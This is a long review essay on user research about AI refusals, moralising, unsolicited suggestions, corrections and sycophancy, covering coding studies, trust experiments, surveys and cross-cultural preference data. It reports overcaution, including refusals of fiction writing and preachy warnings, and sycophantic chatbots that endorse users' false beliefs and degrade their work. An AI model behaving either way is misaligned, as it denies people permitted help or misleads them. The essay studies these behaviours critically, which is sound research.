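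Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. This decline may matter less than it seems, because a refusal can contain both an apology and a lecture. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that refusals tended to open apologetically and then advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

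Both works describe what models write, but not how users react to it. A safety classifier had also labelled the prompts in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* unsafe, so the paper's percentages don't show how often models moralise in reply to an ordinary question.

### Unasked help with programming

Most of the user studies come from programming, where an assistant can read someone's code and comment on it unprompted. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students code for one 20-minute session with an ordinary chat assistant and another with one of three proactive versions that also offered unsolicited suggestions.

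| Proactive version | Wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in test cases passed | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 20 seconds | 3 | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the change | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version improved students' work about as much as the version with previews, but far fewer students preferred it to ordinary chat. Some called it "distracting" and "annoying".

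The high preference for the other two versions may be partly because students didn't have to explain their code, which the ordinary assistant couldn't see. The comparison among the three proactive versions is fairer because all of them could see the code. But the researchers had also removed some guiding prompts from the persistent version, and worse suggestions may have added to the annoyance.

Students who disliked the suggestions in any version complained that they were irrelevant, and none said they were incorrect. Of the 69 suggestions formally accepted into the chat, 18 fixed bugs the students had not yet run into, another 18 proposed new functions, and only one explained existing code. These counts are not adjusted for how often each kind of suggestion appeared, but they show that people will accept an unsolicited correction to their own work.

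### When to interrupt

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 people programmed with three versions of an assistant. One mostly waited for prompts, while the other two also started conversations and edited code themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the first version 1.56 for disruption and the basic proactive version 4.61. The third version, which also used a moving cursor to show where it was working, scored 3.78. The researchers credit such signals with reducing disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

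Participants used 53% of the assistant's 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They responded most often when the assistant spoke up after they had changed several lines (73%) or run the program (67%). They ignored about half of the messages that appeared whenever they finished a block of code. In many of these messages, the assistant only acknowledged that the block was complete and asked whether the participant needed more help.

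Disruptions were about three times as frequent per interaction when people were writing code they had already planned as when they were debugging. Someone debugging has usually just seen the program fail and may welcome a suggestion.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested a similar feature during real work. Fifteen professional developers completed the five-day study in an editor made by JetBrains, where the two lead researchers work. The feature appeared at three moments, and developers could open its suggestions, dismiss them or ignore them.

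Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after a commit, which saves a finished change to a project's history. They opened 46% of those that appeared after they had given the assistant an unclear instruction. When the suggestions came after they had declined one of the assistant's edits, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%, and one developer said these felt "like advertisement".

These results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, but after a declined edit, it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. Developers may also open a suggestion without accepting it. Only 27% of the developers considered the suggestions reliable, although 66% said the feature helped them finish tasks faster. Kuo and colleagues report that engagement stayed stable over the five days, but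 the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so some people who found the feature annoying may have dropped out of the figures.

The studies seem to conflict on whether a pause is a good time to interrupt. Pu and colleagues found that people who stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to be left alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, students liked an assistant that offered suggestions after a five-second pause, as long as it didn't do so too often. This is probably because its suggestions were one-line summaries in a side panel, which students could easily ignore, whereas the assistant in Pu and colleagues' experiment could edit the code directly. Developers who tried an early version of the JetBrains feature also found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself, and preferred a small notice that let them choose whether to open it.

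### Correcting errors of fact

A factual correction contradicts something the user believes, unlike a code suggestion, which concerns something she is making. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often people deferred to an assistant that disagreed with them. Participants completed four rounds with a helpful, mixed or unhelpful assistant and received feedback as they went.

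People accepted corrections from the helpful assistant 80% of the time in the first round and 95% in the fourth. With the mixed assistant the rate fell from 77% to 54%, and with the unhelpful one from 56% to 35%. People also liked the unhelpful assistant less. A record of being right therefore seems to make people more willing to accept corrections, though most accepted them from the helpful assistant before it had any record.

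In a final test, participants still gave way to the unhelpful assistant 61% of the time, more than chance would predict, so they hadn't fully learned to ignore bad corrections. Acceptance alone is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant should have spoken up, because users may be wrong to accept a correction. The assistant's role in this experiment was also to argue for a claim, so its objections probably surprised people less than they would in the middle of an ordinary task. Users of everyday chatbots also rarely find out so quickly who was right.

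People may find correction harder to accept in front of others. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that corrects factual errors in group conversations. In its "hand-raise" mode, the assistant holds back a correction until someone lets it speak. The researchers argue that this makes the correction feel invited and lets the group decide whether hearing it is worth the embarrassment.

That interpretation is plausible, but their sessions were not a strong test of embarrassment. A member of the research team led every session, and many of the errors were planted and so exposed nobody's real ignorance, though participants made another 32 on their own. A private chat has no audience, so asking permission first may help less there, and it delays the correction.

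### Complaints about preaching

None of these experiments tested moral comment, so the evidence on whether users dislike it consists largely of complaints. *I used to love Claude*, an Android Authority opinion piece from July 2026, gives a detailed one. The writer wanted help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, saying it was uncomfortable presenting such material as fact, and still refused after the writer explained that the story was fiction. The same prompts worked in a new conversation.

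The writer minded the inconsistency more than the caution. The writer had earlier received "honest notes" and some preaching, but accepted these when Claude eventually did the task. The article also reports that later attempts to provoke pushback succeeded only once in about half a dozen chats, and that many people use Claude every day without this problem.

The article's poll on whether Claude users had "noticed the chatbot pushing back harder" drew 631 votes. The result can't show how common the experience is, because readers chose whether to vote and those with a grievance had more reason to. They also voted beside an article that complained about this behavior. The poll didn't cover whether the pushback was justified or whether anyone cancelled a subscription because of it.

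The site's readers may also differ from AI users in general. Android Authority's *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever* reports that 71.5% of more than 2,000 voters in another of the site's polls preferred Google's Gemini to ChatGPT, perhaps because the site covers Google's phone software.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's March announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), acknowledges similar feedback that the previous version could seem "overly cautious or preachy" and sometimes refused questions it could safely answer. The company says the update "significantly reduces" unnecessary refusals and tones down moralising before an answer.

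One of its examples is a request for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. The older model began by explaining that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then gave the basic physics. The newer one agreed to help and asked for details such as the arrow's weight and speed. In another, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The older model opened by assuring them that "you're not broken", and the newer one left this out. The line assumes the user felt something they hadn't mentioned, though it contains no moral judgment. Some complaints about preaching may be about this kind of presumption.

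The announcement includes figures on factual errors, but none on how often the model moralised before and after the change or how users reacted, so it doesn't show that the change made users happier. OpenAI evidently considered the complaints worth acting on, which is some evidence that they were common or damaging.

Cutting warnings could also remove ones that people need. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on tests of disallowed sexual content and self-harm, although the company saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model online. The card doesn't attribute the lower scores to the change in tone, and the two models may differ in other ways. On a set of health conversations, the new model was better at expressing uncertainty when a question had no certain answer, which suggests that a model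 can drop needless caveats and keep useful ones.

### Relevance, timing, brevity and blame

The student experiment gives the best evidence that too many interruptions reduce acceptance. The programming studies consistently found that people are more receptive after finishing a step, but none randomized the timing while keeping the suggestions the same. Participants usually cited relevance as their reason for liking or disliking a suggestion, so relevance is a reasonable priority for developers, even though no experiment deliberately varied it.

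The case for brevity is weaker. Developers in the JetBrains study disagreed about it. One wanted "fine-grained comments", while another saw "no need for explanation text". OpenAI moved further towards short replies in May, when it promised "clearer, more concise answers" in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). According to heise's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, the company reports about 26% fewer words and 36% fewer lines, but these figures don't measure how people received the replies.

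There is little evidence on how users react when an assistant blames them, beyond complaints and a theory of politeness. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Pasch, who found a small penalty on Arena for answers that included a moral reservation. But his category combined general cautions with remarks about the user, and only those remarks imply that the user has done something wrong.

Developers don't need a better study before they stop assistants from guessing at users' motives when nothing in the request supports the guess. An assistant writing the menu can finish it and add one line warning about the peanuts. The warning will be just as clear without a comment on what responsible businesses do.

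## Tasks and settings in which users value challenge

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed written answers from the 1,500 people in the PRISM survey and found that people ask for truthfulness more than any other value in AI. The respondents were English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. They had to imagine instructing an AI model and describe "what characteristics, personality traits or features you believe the AI should consistently exhibit". Their answers averaged 40 words.

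Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers. The next most common category, helpfulness and friendliness, appeared in 23%. Only 5% wanted an obedient AI, and two people wanted a loyal one. Respondents may have taken obedience for granted in a machine, so these low figures don't show that they would accept a refusal. The percentages are approximate because two people who independently labelled a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

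Asking for truth is not quite the same as asking for pushback. Some respondents meant facts from reliable sources, others meant hearing all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they felt political correctness held back. Eighteen percent objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence people, often because they wanted to make up their own minds. They would probably accept an assistant that told the woman with the meal-delivery plan that nothing supports her figure of 2,000 subscribers, but they might be less happy with one that kept urging her to give up the business.

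Limits on what AI may say divided people more. Of the 11% who mentioned limits, about two-thirds wanted them and 23% rejected them. One critic of limits described a model that refused to help a user rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

The PRISM answers predate April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for flattering users too much. Newer surveys have covered flattery directly. In May 2026, Rainie and Husser (2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, which range from amusement and relationship advice to romantic chat (Rainie, 2026, *The Age of Companion Bots Has Arrived*). Asked "Does AI ever seem to..." and given a list of possible faults, 35% chose "Agree with you too much", more than chose any other fault.

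Users can notice flattery without objecting to it. Heavy users were more likely than light users to report it (39% compared with 23%), yet they have kept using AI the most. In the whole sample, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 users of its assistant, Claude, in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews and asked, among other things, whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers, and found that 10.8% of users worried about AI being too agreeable or permissive, 11.7% about AI being too restricted and 26.7% about unreliability. The 10.8% is lower than the 35% in the American survey, probably partly because these users had no list to choose from.

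A person can have both of the first two worries and want an assistant that refuses less but criticises more. Some complaints about unreliability are also about mistaken pushback. For example, a Brazilian employee had to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong, and compared it to "a person who wouldn't admit their mistake".

### When agreement stops being evidence

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how praise and agreement combine. They had 224 people in the United States each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Each chatbot began with arguments on both sides and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then adopted that opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot praised the participant and the other stayed neutral and professional.

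Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. A low rating meant that its replies felt artificial or insincere, or that it seemed to be pretending in order to please. The table shows the average ratings.

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but start to suspect a motive when several arrive together. Once they do, the agreement tells them little. This follows from the standard rule for updating a belief. If an assistant praises a business plan, then

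odds that the plan is sound, after the praise = odds before × P(praise if sound) / P(praise if weak)

Suppose the woman thinks the odds that her plan is sound are one to one. Praise from an assistant that praises 80% of sound plans and 20% of weak ones is good evidence, because it raises those odds to four to one, while praise from an assistant that praises 95% of both leaves them unchanged. Many participants who used the chatbot that both praised and agreed with them had this kind of suspicion. One compared it to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously.

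Participants were less suspicious when the chatbot agreed in a neutral tone. One thought he had persuaded it by "making good points", but it had been instructed to agree with whatever he said, so its agreement was not evidence that his points were good.

The findings are less certain than the explanation. The interaction between praise and agreement accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Judging by the published margins of error, neither gap in the table is reliable by itself, though it is more certain that the two gaps run in opposite directions. The claim that praise combined with agreement lowers trust comes from a statistical model linking trust to authenticity, not from a direct comparison of trust in the four chatbots. Still, the pattern resembles one in the tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where agreement hardly increased trust in the assistant's integrity when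 the reply was warm.

Participants were also less irritated by the chatbots that adopted their opinion, and found less fault with them. So an assistant can seem fake and still be easier to talk to than one that keeps mentioning the other side.

*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the researchers want assistants to signal when they adapt a reply to the user. In theory, this would let users discount the agreement. It is unclear how many would, because people who enjoy having their opinions confirmed may ignore the signal.

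### Repairing code with a flattering assistant

The experiment on self-driving cars dealt with a matter of opinion, so it couldn't show whether agreement made anyone's work worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers, asking 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs with four planted errors each. Each student had a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. Both chatbots used the same underlying model and received a note about any misconception in the student's question, but the researchers instructed the sycophantic one to go along with the misconception.

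On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots a similar number of misconceived questions, but 47% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot went into following bad advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

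The students rated the corrective and sycophantic chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they gave the corrective one higher marks for offering alternative ideas and felt that the program had improved more with it. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreeableness. Some blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help, thinking they had asked the wrong questions.

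This is encouraging for developers because correction greatly improved the work without an obvious drop in approval. But a study of 24 people could have missed a moderate dislike. The corrective chatbot was also polite, and in a sample reply it called the student's suggestion a "great idea" before correcting it. Its corrections were probably more reliable than an everyday assistant's, because the system that identified misconceptions had the solutions.

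Even so, one student rejected the chatbot's correct warning that a program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned its training examples too closely to handle new ones. The student was sure that it was not, ignored the suggested fix, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

Users reacted more negatively to sycophancy in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an earlier study with 100 participants. People whose assistant agreed with false beliefs relied on it 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell, while trust rose in the comparison group. The mistakes may have been easier to notice than those in an unfamiliar program.

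Trials before the main debugging study also suggest how users could get better advice. When students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved similarly because the students had stated no belief to agree with. The researchers therefore had participants write down their own theories first. A user who wants an independent opinion could keep her theory to herself, for example by asking which assumption in the plan is weakest without mentioning that she thinks it is the delivery cost.

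### Discovering a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether an assistant can mislead people without stating anything false. They asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. After the first round, an AI agent supplied the sets.

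| How the agent behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The agent in the last row was GPT-5.1 with its usual behaviour. People who used it did no better than those whose agent was instructed to confirm their guess. Few people in either group found the rule, but confidence rose in both. A fifth agent was instructed to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

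The formula for praise also explains why confirming examples are so convincing. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 100 and a participant guesses "even numbers rising by two". That guess fits 48 sets, while the true rule fits 125,000, counting repeats and every order. If the agent picked examples at random from the sets that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would have a 1 in 48 chance of appearing under the participant's guess and a 1 in 125,000 chance under the true rule, so seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the guess by about 2,600. But the agent chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the guess, and would have done so under either rule, so the odds should not change. A participant who doesn't know how the agent picks its examples can reason perfectly and still become sure of the wrong answer.

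The random examples helped most, but Batista and Griffiths did not report whether people liked them. Most people in that group never found the rule and finished much less confident than they started. About 16% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the agent confirmed. Some may have left in frustration, but the missing ratings could have other causes.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos measured both help and liking in an experiment on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they rely on a computer's advice, for example by having them decide before they see it. The designs that most reduced reliance on bad advice also received the worst ratings. The students in the debugging study, by contrast, liked the helpful chatbot about as much as the harmful one. This may be because a correction that comes with a fix saves the user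 work, while cognitive forcing adds to it.

### An AI devil's advocate

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the other members favour. An AI assistant could take that role, and the agent that contradicted each guess played a simple version of it. More people found the rule with that agent than with GPT-5.1's usual behaviour, but only about half as many as found it with random examples.

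This is probably because an example chosen to contradict a guess still depends on that guess. To contradict "rises by two", the agent might offer 2-8-14, and the participant could then guess that the numbers rise in equal steps. A random set such as 40-6-22 would rule out both ideas. A group testing a decision may therefore learn more by asking an assistant for relevant facts before revealing which option it prefers.

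A group can't judge a plan by the fact that an assistant objected to it if the assistant objects to every plan, just as it can't rely on praise from an assistant that praises every plan. The objecting assistant's arguments could still be useful if they contain something the group had overlooked.

Group members may accept criticism more easily from an assistant in this role because they know it would have criticised anyone's proposal, but they could also ignore it for the same reason. Batista and Griffiths tested people individually, and the voice assistant in *Jarvis* corrected facts in group conversations without arguing against a decision, so neither study shows which reaction is more common.

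### Conditions that might make challenge welcome

It seems reasonable to expect people to want more challenge when mistakes are costly, when they soon learn who was right, when their identity is not at stake, and when they have asked for criticism. The evidence for each condition is mostly indirect.

| Condition | Closest evidence | Have researchers varied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are costly | Interviews with people in high-stakes professions | No |
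| Feedback comes quickly | Rising acceptance of corrections from a reliable assistant | No, only the assistant's reliability |
| The user's identity is not at stake | Arguments with Claude about relationships and other subjects | No |
| The user asked for criticism | Experiments with unprompted programming help | For help, but not for criticism |

**High-stakes work.** Anthropic found that people in law, finance, government and healthcare were nearly twice as likely as average to describe both relying on AI's judgment and suffering from its mistakes. People in these fields evidently think about accuracy, but they may not enjoy it when an assistant objects. Businesses lose money when an assistant is wrong, so their purchases would be a better test. Researchers could also pay one group of participants for correct decisions and another a flat fee, then let both choose between an agreeable assistant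 and a critical one.

**Quick feedback.** Feedback may increase users' demand for challenge only when it shows that the assistant was right and the user was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people accepted a helpful assistant's corrections more often as the rounds went on. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback caused the increase. The debugging study suggests that quick feedback alone is not enough, because students could run the program and see its score after every change, but most still failed to connect their poor results with the chatbot's agreeableness.

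Anthropic found that 21% of users seeking relationship guidance argued with Claude, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users argued, compared with 9% when they didn't. Users may resent being challenged about their private lives, or they may argue because Claude has heard only one side of the story and got it wrong.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that identity matters as much as one might expect. Siding with the user raised a reply's rated quality less when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined being in someone else's. If identity were decisive, the effect should have been larger in people's own conflicts. But the comparison is weak because one experiment used a live chat and the other a single written reply. A proper test would give the same criticism of a text to its author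 and to someone who had no part in writing it.

**A request for criticism.** Students and developers used unrequested programming suggestions, but these offered help more than criticism. In Naveed and Fain's study of email writing, everyone asked for feedback, so no group received it unasked. Researchers could easily test whether the request matters by giving the same comments on a draft to people who asked for a critique and to people who asked only for a spelling check.

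An assistant can create this last condition by offering criticism before giving it. After writing the launch material, it could ask the woman whether she would like it to check the subscriber figure. This gives her a choice, but it won't help if she is confident enough to say no. The students in the debugging study didn't know which of their ideas were wrong, and people like them may need corrections they would never think to request. For an error as serious as a guaranteed 20% return, the assistant should raise the problem without asking first.

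## Differences between individuals and cultures

An assistant's average rating can stay the same after it starts objecting to users' plans, even if half the users welcome the objections and half resent them.

| Group | Agreeing reply | Objecting reply | Effect of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, although both groups reacted. A characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect is a moderator, and researchers usually look for one by fitting an equation such as

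rating = a + b × O + c × G + d × O × G

O is 1 for the objecting reply and 0 for the agreeing one, and G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Here a is 4, b and c are both 1, and d is −2. Only d measures moderation, because it is the difference between the two groups' reactions to an objection. If group B had rated every reply one point higher than group A did, c would still be 1 but d would be 0.

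PRISM participants gave an AI model reflecting their own values an average rating of 54 out of 100, which is close to neutral, but individual answers varied widely. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the answers formed roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26, so about a third of people answered below 28 or above 80. Participants agreed much more about factual accuracy and helpfulness, where the standard deviation was around 15.

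### Personality, age and experience with AI

In their experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of the AI's agreement depended on age, gender, ethnicity, the five standard personality dimensions, attitudes to AI or how often people used it. None of these reliably changed how much agreement raised people's ratings of quality, trust or likelihood of returning.

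Several traits did affect ratings in general. In the tone experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that participants' likelihood of returning rose by 0.46 points with each extra point on the scale of attitudes to AI. Men scored 0.44 points lower than women on the same question. Because men were also less keen on the agreeing assistant, a company that showed its customers only an objecting one might mistakenly conclude from such a gap that men dislike pushback.

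In the imagined conflicts of the tone experiment, agreement from the AI did more to convince people that they were in the right if they already thought well of AI. This difference did not appear reliably in the live chats. In Nahar and colleagues' refusal experiment, the need for cognitive closure also moderated the results, but only for opinions of the whole system.

A null result for moderation is less conclusive than it sounds, because differences between groups are harder to detect than average effects. In the live chats, the margin of error for agreement's effect on likelihood of returning was about 0.28 points either way. It doubles to about 0.55 for a comparison of two equal halves of the sample, since each half gives a noisier estimate and the comparison combines both errors. If agreement had raised the rating by 0.35 points in one half and 0.85 in the other, the study would probably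 have missed the difference. It would very likely have detected the difference if one half had preferred the disagreeing assistant, because the average gain was 0.61 points and the halves would then have differed by more than 1.2 points.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their results do suggest that its appeal isn't limited to naive or unusually agreeable people. But the traits they checked did not include political identity, expertise in the subject or attachment to a particular assistant, whose effects are hard to predict. For example, a nurse can quickly tell whether an objection to a drug dose is right, but she may also resent a machine correcting her about her own job.

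### Choosing between three assistants

People also differ in ways the usual list of traits doesn't capture. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants and choose the one they would most like to continue with. One affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting, which makes the comparison cleaner than most earlier ones.

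The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it were more likely to say that their assistant understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two assistants received about 25% and 20%, but not which received which, so at least a fifth of participants preferred the challenging assistant.

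A developer who followed the majority would give everyone the sycophantic version, against the wishes of almost half of them. But each person chose only once, so the split doesn't prove that there are two stable kinds of user. The same person might want an argument one day and sympathy another. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in people's choices between the topics they discussed, which suggests that topic alone doesn't explain the split. Asking the same people to choose again a few weeks later would show how much of the split is lasting.

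Using an assistant for weeks may also change what people want. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three styles or to a group without AI. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day for three weeks. They felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, but the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. Other reactions, such as how people felt after a session, stayed flat or declined slightly. Single-session studies may therefore understate one part of the appeal of agreement, at least for people who return often.

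### What PRISM shows about countries

Most of the experiments on refusal and disagreement recruited people in the United States or Britain. PRISM has a broader sample, whose participants were born in 75 countries and had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. It includes census-matched samples from the United States and Britain, and smaller samples from other countries that were balanced by gender where possible. All participants spoke English and took part through Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

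In one study, refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" lowered a reply's score more than disclaimers in which the model said it had no personal opinions. Refusals, disclaimers, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The estimate pools all participants, so it doesn't show whether people in one region mind refusals more than people in another.

The popularity of models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These shifts are poor evidence about pushback, because the models differed in many other ways. Some of the movement is probably also due to chance, since the favourite varied widely among the top ten models in random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset.

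Preferences are also harder to compare because people asked about different topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, and some models ranked much higher on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. These people still disagreed about the replies.

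People within the same country also disagreed. The model that suited Americans best was their top choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

### Community Alignment and the replies people never see

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person chose between four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. One reply was a model's default, and the researchers selected the other three to express two opposite values and a balanced position. For example, someone who is grieving might get a religious, a secular or a mixed answer.

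In all five countries, the average person preferred something close to the balanced position, but many people clearly favoured one side or the other. Nationality would therefore be a poor guide to which reply someone wanted. The 21 models tested on the same prompts varied much less than people did. Their English replies leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

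Zhang and colleagues studied values and did not test refusals or disagreement, but they identify a problem that also affects research on pushback. When they drew four replies at random from a model, as developers commonly do when collecting preferences, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no reply expressing traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security. As on Arena, votes can't show whether people want an objection if none of the replies they choose from contains one.

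To solve this, they asked one model to write four replies representing diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A researcher could adapt the instruction to ask for four replies that object more or less forcefully.

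The dataset may already allow a rough comparison. Movva and colleagues found that its participants tended to reject replies that took a critical stance, and researchers could repeat that analysis for each country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could also compare reactions to identical replies. The typical participant took part in 26 conversations, enough to begin checking whether a dislike of criticism is a lasting trait.

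### Control, connection and power distance

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked 348 people (127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China) to imagine an ideal AI for a purpose such as managing a home or supporting a team. On a 5-point scale, Chinese respondents rated human control over the AI 0.49 points less important than European Americans did, and a sense of connection with it 1.20 points more important.

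Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions. The percentages here come from the study's average scores.

| Preferred description | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI participates in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| AI interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The survey had no questions about disagreement, so it doesn't show whether Chinese users would accept more pushback than European Americans. They might, since more of them wanted an AI with influence, but people who value connection might also want an assistant that preserves harmony and avoids contradicting them. The Chinese respondents were also about nine years younger on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans.

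A similar problem affects predictions based on national scores for "directness" or "power distance". Power distance, a concept from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, is how much people accept an unequal distribution of power. Ge and colleagues report that studies of culture and computing use Hofstede's frameworks more than any others. A common inference is that people in countries with high power distance would dislike an assistant that contradicts them.

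How people from hierarchical cultures react to an AI assistant's objections depends on whether they see the assistant as a subordinate or an authority. Someone who expects deference from subordinates may find an objection insolent, but someone who defers to experts may accept it more readily than a person from a less hierarchical country would. A culture's directness is also a poor guide to whether people want objections, because it describes how they phrase them. Someone from an indirect culture may still want to hear that nothing supports her sales forecast.

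National scores are also a poor guide to any one person. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve in two countries, and their averages differ by half a standard deviation, which is a sizeable gap. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other only about 64% of the time.

PRISM, Community Alignment and the survey by Ge and colleagues don't test the link between power distance and reactions to AI disagreement, so designers who rely on that link are assuming it exists. Researchers could test it directly by asking people in several countries a factual question, giving them a contrary answer from an AI or a human expert, and recording how often they change their minds. They would also need to measure each participant's attitude to authority.

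### French votes and the problem of language

France has one of the largest public collections of votes outside English. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a government website that collects blind votes in much the same way as Arena. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the data is in French.

The published account ranks the models but does not analyse refusals or disagreement. The site does not record users' ages, occupations or countries, so a vote in French could come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar. Schools and universities use it widely. Termignon and colleagues suspect that people avoid confidential questions because the site may publish their prompts. The votes may therefore cover few of the personal or professional decisions in which an objection matters most.

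Still, the data are public, and researchers could apply Pasch's refusal classifier to them after retraining it on French examples. If refusals won fewer votes in French than in English, the reason could be culture or the models themselves. French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, and Termignon and colleagues warn that outside English, models can be less fluent, use the wrong level of formality and have weaker safeguards. A correction that sounds polite in English might sound rude or clumsy in French, and voters might reject it for that reason.

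Models can also express different values in different languages. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English. People who use the same assistant in these two languages may therefore be reacting to different behaviour. Studies can avoid this problem by using carefully translated fixed replies, as the five-country survey did, but translators still have to decide how blunt each objection should sound.

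### Letting users set the amount of pushback

If people differ and nobody can predict their preferences from age, personality or nationality, a company could ask users how much pushback they want. A setting for this would be easy to build, because Naveed and Fain produced four levels of agreement by changing only a model's instructions. It would also spare users a default chosen by other people. In PRISM, picking a model by the ratings of one group, such as men, tended to leave people outside that group less satisfied.

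But a setting that seems to change only the assistant's manner can also change the facts a user receives. For example, Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version rarely gave the correct answer when a simulated user kept defending a wrong one. An honest label for the lowest setting would have to include a warning that the assistant may repeat the user's mistakes.

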